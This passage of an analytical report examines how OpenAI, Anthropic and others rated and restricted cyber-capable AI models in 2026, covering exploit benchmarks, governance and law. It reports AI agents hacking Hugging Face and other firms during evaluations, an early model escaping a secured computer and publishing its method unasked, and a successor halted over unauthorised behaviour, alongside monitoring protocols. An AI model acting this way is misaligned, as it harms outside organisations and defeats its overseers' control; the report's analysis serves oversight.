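A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can either exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human help or, given a broad goal, carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached this level, and explained the rating in words close to the first condition.

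One piece of evidence was ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives the source code, a short description of each flaw and the fix. It earns credit at 16 stages, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. The model gets five attempts at each flaw and one complete success earns full marks, so a model that succeeded only once in five attempts on every flaw would also score 100%.

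OpenAI also suspected contamination, meaning that information about the flaws was in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the 2023 flaw it was given, so it recalled a 2024 flaw and exploited that instead. The exploit worked on the old version of V8 used in the test, but it would have failed against a browser with the 2024 fix.

The company then built a replacement set from 20 severe V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra managed to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and used far fewer tokens. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch, reports a score of 39% on this set. That may be the share of individual attempts that succeeded, in which case it is not comparable with the best-of-five score of 100%. During this test, Astra also found and used two zero-days, which OpenAI was reporting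 to the software's maintainers.

OpenAI went further in the expert-led tests, asking Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system through previously unknown flaws. It gave the model source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of the task. Human experts monitored the tests for safety and checked the results, but OpenAI barred them from offering ideas or steering the research.

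Astra produced a working browser exploit after 29 hours. The experts found that this build lacked some of the released product's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Opening a web file then let Astra run commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control in less than 12 hours. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the operating system attack combined several flaws, but its system card describes an exploit that used one.

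Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an outside test in which Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found a flaw in a widely used database that let an attacker on the network run commands on the server. It also exploited a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that normally contains such an attack. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. In a separate set of ten multi-stage attacks, Astra completed nine at least once, and its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol.

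| Evidence | Part of the Critical threshold it supports | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, original set | Neither condition directly, since the flaws are known | Astra may have remembered some of them |
| 20 recent V8 flaws | Zero-day condition, through the two unknown flaws | A single piece of software |
| Browser and operating system | Zero-day condition; whole-attack condition in part, since Astra had only a goal | Two targets, in a laboratory |
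| FrontierCyber | Zero-day condition, through flaws in a range of real products | No success against fully hardened targets |
| Irregular's multi-stage attacks | Whole-attack condition | Scenarios, not live organisations |

The evidence is weakest on the word "many" in the zero-day condition. OpenAI describes two hardened targets in its own tests, and Irregular's successes covered more products but none that it considered fully hardened. These accounts may be consistent, because the industry has no agreed definition of "hardened" and Irregular may use a stricter one. In November OpenAI also rated its security model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical. According to NDTV, OpenAI reported that its researchers had used the model to find 81 serious unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to help develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Those numbers are large,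 but they again cover only two targets, and people were involved in the work.

So OpenAI had to generalise from a few difficult targets to many others. That seems reasonable, because specialists have searched browsers and operating systems for flaws for decades, and a model that can break them unaided can probably break much other software. The evidence for the whole-attack condition is weaker, but OpenAI needed only one of the two conditions to hold.

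### The AI Security Institute's simulated network

AISI tests models on the later stages of an attack, using a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to move from machine to machine until it controls the whole network. This takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

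| Test | Complete takeovers | Average steps completed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reported April 2026 | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the strongest | 28.5 |

The April and May figures come from AISI. Digital Watch's earlier *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5 two successes instead of three. The July average comes from a joint test with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). The Decoder, a news site, reports the strongest model's success rate and adds that four publicly available closed models had completed the network by then.

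Ten runs are too few to rule out chance. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six of them about 18% of the time. But the newer version also did better on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. It completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, whereas the older version had never finished it.

The network has no live defenders, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody has given it access, but AISI cannot tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold, which concerns hardened targets. They matter more for Harrow, which is slow to install fixes. In April, five months before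 any OpenAI model was rated Critical, a model could take over a network rather like Harrow's.

### When a developer cannot rule it out

In August, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, based only on preliminary results and expert assessments. It made a firm finding 26 days later. The August decision was a precautionary designation, in which a developer applies a threshold's stricter controls before it knows whether the model has crossed that threshold.

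A developer that treats a harmless model as dangerous loses time and customers, but it can relax the controls later. It may not be able to undo the damage if it treats a dangerous model as harmless.

Such designations are likely to become more common as models become too capable for the tests to measure. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's set of short hacking tasks on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token limit, so AISI could establish only a minimum for its ability. A developer can rule out a threshold only with a test that the model fails. OpenAI had such evidence for GPT-5.6 Sol, which could find flaws and write parts of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. OpenAI therefore rated it High.

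The phrase "cannot rule out" has no defined standard of proof. One developer might use it after a single worrying result, while another might wait until it is nearly certain that the model has reached the threshold. A developer that tests very little may also find nothing worrying. The precaution worked as intended with Astra because OpenAI kept testing and then published a firm finding.

### Whether developers can grade their own models

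OpenAI's judgment is open to objection because the company chose the tests, ran most of them and interpreted the results. It also withheld the names of the browser and the operating system. It had good reason to, since their users might still be at risk, but the omission makes its most important evidence the hardest to check.

OpenAI did, however, publish results that weakened its case for the Critical rating, including the contamination and the missing browser protections. Irregular ran its own tests and also found a large increase in ability. The software makers that received OpenAI's reports can confirm that the flaws exist, but not that Astra found them without help. OpenAI also had a reason to avoid the rating, which brought stricter duties and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. But the rating may have helped advertise the model's power.

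These replies make the Astra rating fairly credible, but they don't settle the objection. The greater danger is that a developer rates a model just below a threshold to avoid the duties that come with reaching it. Outsiders are less likely to notice a missing warning than a dramatic one. Outside testers help most in those cases, if they can test the model with safeguards off and publish what they find. Even then, the developer may still decide the rating, as when Irregular reported what Astra could do and left the classification to OpenAI.

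### Similar results, different classifications

Two developers can also get similar results and classify their models differently. On AISI's expert tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch. AISI's own April report put Mythos Preview at 73%, so such figures can move by several points. Each model also completed the simulated network in 3 of 10 runs. OpenAI rated its models before Astra, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. Anthropic had removed cyber operations from its policy in February, so no cyber threshold applied to Mythos Preview.

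Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 seemed similar partly because the comparison used an early version of Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, that version was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, but the version Anthropic gave to outside users in April was much stronger. AISI's later result of 6 in 10 is consistent with this.

But better testing can't remove the whole difference, because OpenAI would have had to choose between its levels even if both companies had obtained identical scores, and Anthropic had no levels. The classification shows which of a developer's own duties apply. Results from one tester are better for comparing the models themselves, if that tester gave each model the same tools and budget and recorded which version it tested.

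## Release decisions since capable models arrived

Between February and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide several times how to release a model that could do serious offensive cyber work. Nobody can observe how a company would have decided without its written commitment, so the best evidence of the commitment's effect usually comes from comparing what it required with what the company did.

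### OpenAI's first models at High

OpenAI's models scored 27% on capture-the-flag tasks in August 2025 and 76% in November, according to the company's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). By December, before any of its models had reached its High level, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach it.

Two months later OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. As a precaution, it treated the model as High without having firmly established that it reached that level. OpenAI could meet its release commitment for High models by adding safeguards against misuse, and did not have to keep ordinary users out.

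The framework probably influenced this decision, since OpenAI had organised its planning around the High level before any test result required it to. But a company with no framework might also have added safeguards to a model that was good at hacking, so it is uncertain how much difference the framework made.

OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-5.6 Sol and added classifiers that read the model's internal signals. It also used automated attacks to look for universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. In August it introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with extra training in security work, and gave it only to vetted customers of Daybreak, its access programme for defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* presents the programme as a way to equip defenders before attackers use AI at scale.

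Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber therefore had the same rating but different access rules. The framework allows this because it accepts either strong safeguards or trustworthy users as an argument for release. As a result, no one could have predicted from the rating alone who would get each model.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April, Anthropic restricted a model, Claude Mythos Preview, much more severely, although its policy did not require it to. The model could find zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them with little human help. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, according to Anthropic's figures, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security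 researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not put the model on general release. Instead it launched Project Glasswing, which let organisations that maintain important software use the model for security work only. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

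Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that this release decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic's assessment under that policy found that catastrophic risks remained low. The policy had no cyber threshold, so Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to anyone without crossing one. The footnote doesn't mention Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so it leaves open whether that framework influenced the decision.

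Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February, the day the rewritten policy took effect without its old entry on cyber operations. The old entry had required only an investigation, so removing it did not free Anthropic from any duty to withhold the model. The timing alone therefore doesn't show that Anthropic dropped the entry because it had just built a model that matched it.

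Anthropic said it restricted access because wide access could help attackers as well as defenders, and because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on a less capable Opus model first.

A third possible motive is publicity. Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement about it, but he thought the caution was justified in this case. He also checked Anthropic's claim about a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system and found a recent fix in code of about that age. Anthropic may well have welcomed the publicity, but giving up general sales of its best model was an expensive way to get it.

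Readers of the forum LessWrong disagreed about what the footnote meant. One interpretation in the discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* was that the policy had failed to control the release. A commenter replied that Anthropic was using a limited release to deal with a specific threat, different from the dangers the policy covered. These readings are compatible, because the policy did not control the release and Anthropic had not written it to control releases on cyber grounds. Anthropic could therefore have lifted the restriction a week later without breaking a promise.

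The policy did impose one duty. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, another LessWrong post, argues that Anthropic was late, because the launch announcement already contained testimonials from partners who had used the model. It rejects as unprincipled the possible defence that public deployment began only when about 40 more organisations got access on 7 April.

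The system card confirms that some outside pilot users had early versions of the model. Whether Anthropic broke its rule depends on whether giving a model to a few partners counts as releasing it. A policy written with general release in mind can easily leave that unclear.

### One model in two forms

On 9 June Anthropic released its next model in two configurations, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards in Mythos 5 but offered it only to a small number of trusted partners, starting with those in Project Glasswing.

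This followed the plan Anthropic announced in April. The company did not intend to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to offer models of that class widely once it could block their most dangerous outputs. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a newsletter commentary by thezvi, called Fable 5 the best publicly available model.

Anthropic's policy has thresholds for biological weapons but none for cyber, so the company could loosen its blocks on cyber, but not those on biology, without regard to a threshold. The continued restriction on Mythos 5 again depended on Anthropic's judgement rather than on a rule about hacking.

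### Break-ins before release

A release commitment cannot prevent harm that a model causes before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal cyber evaluation.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, and about a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible. The agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the evaluation, and it concluded from later tests that they would have prevented the break-in. Even if that is right, those safeguards were meant for customers' use of the model, and the break-in happened during an evaluation that involved no customers.

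Other developers disclosed similar incidents. On 30 July Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. In August Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked a company after a configuration error in tests run by Irregular gave the model internet access. In September Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. KTVU reports that Google disclosed the hacks after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, and that Gemini had guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two.

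Internal use carries similar risks, but promises about general release do not cover it. Anthropic's staff used versions of Mythos Preview for 42 days before the April announcement. Anthropic had reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours beforehand, the first time it had held such a review, but later admitted that it had not known how much risk the early versions posed. In one test, researchers told an early version to escape from a secured computer and send a message. It did both and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites.

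### The Astra delay

On 6 August, less than a month after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. The two events led to overlapping pauses, only one of which had much to do with the cyber threshold.

OpenAI's duties at the Critical level apply during development, and on 7 August the company announced that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Anthropic had earlier withheld Mythos Preview, which restricted access to the model but not its development.

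OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. This training rewards a model for good results on tasks, and for these models it often involves running code. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI attributed its slower pace to the break-in, the evidence about Astra and the rapid progress of its research. In its September account, the company linked the pause more directly to Hugging Face. Many Astra workloads were still on hold in mid-August because OpenAI had not yet moved them into more secure environments.

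OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. That run was for future versions of Astra, so the hold does not show that the version about to go on sale was late.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, which is all the framework requires.

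OpenAI initially let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced security work and planned to add approved defenders later. It warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI accepted this drawback for defenders because the abilities that help them could also make attackers more effective.

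This case is the strongest evidence that the framework changed a decision. The framework imposed a duty during development, and OpenAI announced measures matching that duty the day after it reached its August conclusion. But the effect on the release date was modest. The release came only 28 days after the conclusion, and OpenAI would have needed some of that time to finish testing anyway.

### GPT-6 Cyber and Gemini 4

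On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its Critical-rated security model. At first only select customers of Daybreak Red, the tier for authorised offensive testing, could use it. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved Daybreak Red customers within weeks. OpenAI also made GPT-5.6-Cyber available to all of these customers on 5 November.

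The purpose of the product explains this restriction better than the Critical rating does. Customers want GPT-6 Cyber for exactly the work that misuse safeguards normally block, so OpenAI had to rely on knowing who the customers were rather than on refusals. The rating doesn't explain much, because GPT-5.6-Cyber was rated only High and had also gone to vetted users alone, while Astra was rated Critical and went to the public.

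Google first restricted access to its model Gemini 4 Argon. It then rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost that is weak evidence on its own. If the count is right, the initial restriction did not delay the series for long. The reason for the restriction is also unclear, because a developer may limit access when it is short of computing power as well as when it fears misuse.

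### Promises about training

After the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic made more promises about what they would do before a model was ready to release. OpenAI's August requirements cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as Sol. Classifiers check the model's internal signals for each piece of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

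For Astra, OpenAI extended the monitoring to every use of the model with tools. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it watched, though this varied widely. The extra computing makes the promise more credible than a statement of principle, but it also gives OpenAI a reason to cut back on monitoring later. OpenAI described the requirements in a blog post and promised to include them in a revised framework.

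On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. KTVU attributes the halt to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers and to the company's need to weigh the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Vetting customers and strengthening refusals of malicious requests would not have solved the problem, because the model might act without authorisation even when no user was malicious.

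Anthropic announced its own measures on 30 November, and news reports partly ran them together. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, presented the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* separates the decisions more clearly:

- Anthropic moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.
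- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better misuse classifiers.
- It limited its employees' use of one frontier model while testing continued.
- It began experimenting with a 14-day wait before a newly trained model that advances its capabilities could help develop a successor.

Only the second measure restricts release because of misuse. Johnson quotes chief executive Dario Amodei explaining that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Amodei called the pause recent but gave no starting date in the quoted passage. Anthropic had announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the pause either began after that or applied to other models.

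Anthropic delayed training for different reasons, to protect its model weights from theft and to make the next model's behaviour more reliable. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei denied that an incident had prompted the delay and was prepared to extend it if progress by January was too slow. He considered the six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

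Anthropic's policy does not explain the release pause, since version 3.4 has no cyber threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives a strategic reason for voluntary restraint in general, arguing that a company can show that responsible practices are possible and so put pressure on its competitors to adopt them. He also calls for legislation, and a company that has already accepted a delay is in a better position to ask for a law that would delay everyone. A strategic motive need not make the pause insincere, but it does mean that Anthropic may keep pausing only while it thinks others might follow.

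### The decisions compared

The table lists the causes that best fit the evidence. "No cyber threshold" refers to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Decision in 2026 | What the developer had found | What its text required | What it did | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February | Possible High capability | Safeguards before release | Released it with safeguards | The framework, at least in part |
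| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Zero-days found and exploited in major systems | No cyber threshold | Withheld it from general release and gave partners access | Anthropic's judgement, and a lack of adequate safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Powerful capabilities in cyber and biology | No cyber threshold | Released one version with blocks and kept the other for partners | The plan announced in April |
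| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber | High capability | Safeguards before release | Strengthened Sol's classifiers and kept the Cyber version for vetted users | The framework for the safeguards, the product's purpose for the vetting |
| GPT-6 Astra, August to September | Possible, then confirmed, Critical capability | Safeguards during development and before release | Paused some work, then released it with limits | The framework and the Hugging Face break-in |
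| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Safeguards against misbehaviour at High or Critical | Halted the rollout | The model's behaviour |
| GPT-6 Cyber, November | Critical capability | Safeguards during development and before release | Gave it to vetted customers | Mainly the product's purpose |
| Anthropic's new frontier models, November | Misuse classifiers below its own standard | No cyber threshold | Paused general release | Anthropic's judgement and strategy |

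Developers can show restraint without a written cyber threshold. Anthropic had none, yet it withheld a finished model from the public in April and paused releases again in the autumn. OpenAI, which had the more demanding policy, released a model within two days of finding that it crossed the policy's cyber threshold. These cases might suggest that written policies have little effect on release decisions.

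OpenAI's framework affected work that outsiders rarely see. It gave the company a reason to prepare safeguards in December 2025 and to secure Astra's development before OpenAI was certain what the model could do. A written commitment also lets outsiders notice when a company departs from it. Anthropic's restraint in April, by contrast, depended on the views of the people in charge at the time, who were under no obligation to decide the same way about the next model.

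### How long the restrictions lasted

A restriction on one model gains less time if a comparable model soon reaches the public. The table shows the time from the start of each restriction to the first general release of a model with similar or greater underlying ability, as far as the ratings and the developers' descriptions allow a comparison.

| Restricted model | Restriction began | Comparable general release | Gap |
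|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Fable 5, 9 June | 63 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Fable 5, the same model with blocks, 9 June | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 August | Astra itself, 3 September | 28 days |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | August | Astra, 3 September | Less than five weeks |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | Astra, also rated Critical, 3 September | None, as Astra had been out for 63 days |

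The comparisons involving the Cyber models are rough. Astra was clearly better at exploitation than Sol, the model on which OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber, but it may not have been better than GPT-5.6-Cyber itself. Astra and GPT-6 Cyber could also differ in capability, even though both were rated Critical.

Rivals may have shortened Anthropic's lead in April. GPT-5.5 matched only the early version of Mythos Preview in AISI's tests, so it was probably not a full substitute for the stronger version that Anthropic's partners received. But by July several publicly available models could take over AISI's simulated network.

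All these gaps concern what a model could do without its safeguards. Ordinary users of Fable 5 and Astra could not, just by asking, get everything that vetted users could. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and OpenAI planned to offer GPT-6 Cyber only to approved customers. If the thief who is after Harrow's records can defeat Fable 5's safeguards, the April restriction delayed them by about nine weeks. If not, the thief still lacks that help from Anthropic.

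Nine weeks can be enough for a software maker to fix a flaw that a Glasswing partner found, but probably not for Harrow to install the fix.

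## Whether a developer can be held to its word

Pressure on a developer to keep a release commitment can come from people inside the company, from outsiders who grade its policies and conduct, and from governments that can sue or fine it. Normally only the people inside help decide whether to release a model, and the others mostly act afterwards.

### Who decides inside the company

OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice on a release, though the board can reverse that decision. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, recommends in its *AI Safety Index* that OpenAI end leadership's power to override the group. If the group had judged Astra's safeguards too weak in September, leadership could still have released the model unless the board reversed the decision.

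In a November blog post, OpenAI described the arrangement more loosely, writing that its decisions on whether protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. The post doesn't replace the framework, but OpenAI has also called the framework out of date, so it is unclear which describes current practice.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists. This matters because the advisory group can only weigh evidence that somebody has gathered for it.

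One part of OpenAI's governance is binding. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared the company's 2025 restructuring after it signed an agreement with security commitments. These included an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report.

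At Anthropic, either the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer could in principle refuse to approve a Risk Report, and the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have a say in some cases. But these approvals cover the periodic report, not each release. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body, if any, can halt a deployment at Google DeepMind without the executives' agreement.

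### When staff report a breach

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to let some employees report anonymously, inside the company, if they believe in good faith that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or that it has broken the law. The company must update the employee on its investigation every month and inform its directors of such reports every quarter. According to the National Law Review, the law also forbids retaliation, and employees who win a case can recover their lawyers' fees.

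These protections cover staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company may not qualify. The company does not have to delay a release while it investigates. A tester who thinks a model's classifiers are too weak can make sure the directors know, but perhaps only after the model is released.

A developer can also have a good whistleblowing policy but a culture that discourages criticism. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's policy reasonable on paper but faulted the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars the person who signs it from criticising the company.

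### What outside grades measure

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve written safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it divides responsibility for doing so. The researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores so that others could check them.

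Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so most companies could have improved a great deal by copying their peers. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

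Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written frameworks, so a company could score well and then ignore its own framework. They also checked only whether a commitment was present, not its quality. Anthropic's score of 34% is for a policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

The Future of Life Institute tried to grade conduct as well. It collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, including how they test for dangerous capabilities and how they treat whistleblowers. Seven experts then gave each company a grade in six areas. The table shows the companies' overall grades and their grades in the two areas closest to release commitments, as of summer 2026.

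| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Each expert chose how much weight to give the evidence, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't reconstruct how the experts reached a grade. The overall grade also covers matters unrelated to hacking, such as watermarks and military contracts. Evidence collection ended on 3 June, about five weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's lead in risk assessment is therefore weak evidence of how well it controlled its own tests.

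Anthropic's overall grade was C+ both before and after it gave up its unilateral pause pledge. The reviewers criticised the leading companies for weakening such pledges, and the institute asked Anthropic to restore its own. But judging by the grade, giving up the pledge did the company little harm.

The index also shows that Z.ai missed a commitment. By signing the Seoul commitments in 2024, the company agreed to publish a safety framework before the summit in France, but the institute found in 2026 that it had none. Z.ai has since put its name to a risk management framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI, and nobody penalised it for the delay.

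AI companies' older promises can be judged over a longer period. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, including commitments to test products before release and protect model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies' public behaviour against them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%.

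Companies may guard their weights better than the low score suggests. An outsider cannot tell a company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it from one that does nothing, and companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their defences.

The promises also varied in scope. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 made commitments about models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, while the eight that joined in September made them about models more powerful than their own best. A company well behind the leaders could therefore have released a new model that the September terms covered but the July terms did not.

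### What European and American law requires

The European Union's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Its strictest rules cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. As Stelling and colleagues explain, developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the EU's Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

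The Code treats cyber offence as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. This covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including cases where a model lowers the barriers for attackers or automates finding and exploiting flaws. Signatories must define measurable tiers for this risk, which probably explains why OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has cyber tiers. Anthropic has signed the Code, so it must address cyber offence in its legal documents even though its Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold.

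Meta refused to sign the Code when it came out in 2025. The Act still binds Meta, but the company has to show compliance some other way. The Act relaxes some duties for open-source models, though not for those with systemic risk. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

SB 53 leaves more to the developer. A company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earns over $500 million a year must publish its own framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.Law, a company that fails to comply with its framework owes up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. Only the attorney general can sue.

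Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody may soon die or be seriously injured. From 2027 the office will publish information about these incidents every year, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). But it will combine the reports and remove the names, so the public won't learn which companies had incidents.

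The California law is also poorly suited to ordinary misuse. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and the harm could exceed roughly the same limits as those in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The theft from Harrow meets neither condition, because the thief directs the model and the damage is far too small. A developer could therefore comply fully with SB 53 and do nothing about such thieves. The EU's Code does cover people who use a model to carry out attacks, but only large-scale ones.

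New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. An Illinois bill, SB 315, would also bind developers to their published frameworks.

| Instrument | Open-weight developers | Developers abroad | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Covered if the model poses a systemic risk | Covered if they offer the model in the EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
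| California's SB 53 | Covered, with the framework duty only for large companies | No exemption, but harder to sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Covered if large enough | Covered if the model is in use in New York | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU could fine a foreign developer of an open-weight model and stop it from offering the model in Europe, but could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

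Governments can also act regardless of what a company has promised. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. The department used an export-control directive and cited national security. The order affected a finished model's availability more directly than anything in the framework laws, but such a power depends on the government of the day, and companies can't plan around it as they can around a published threshold.

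### California's case against OpenAI

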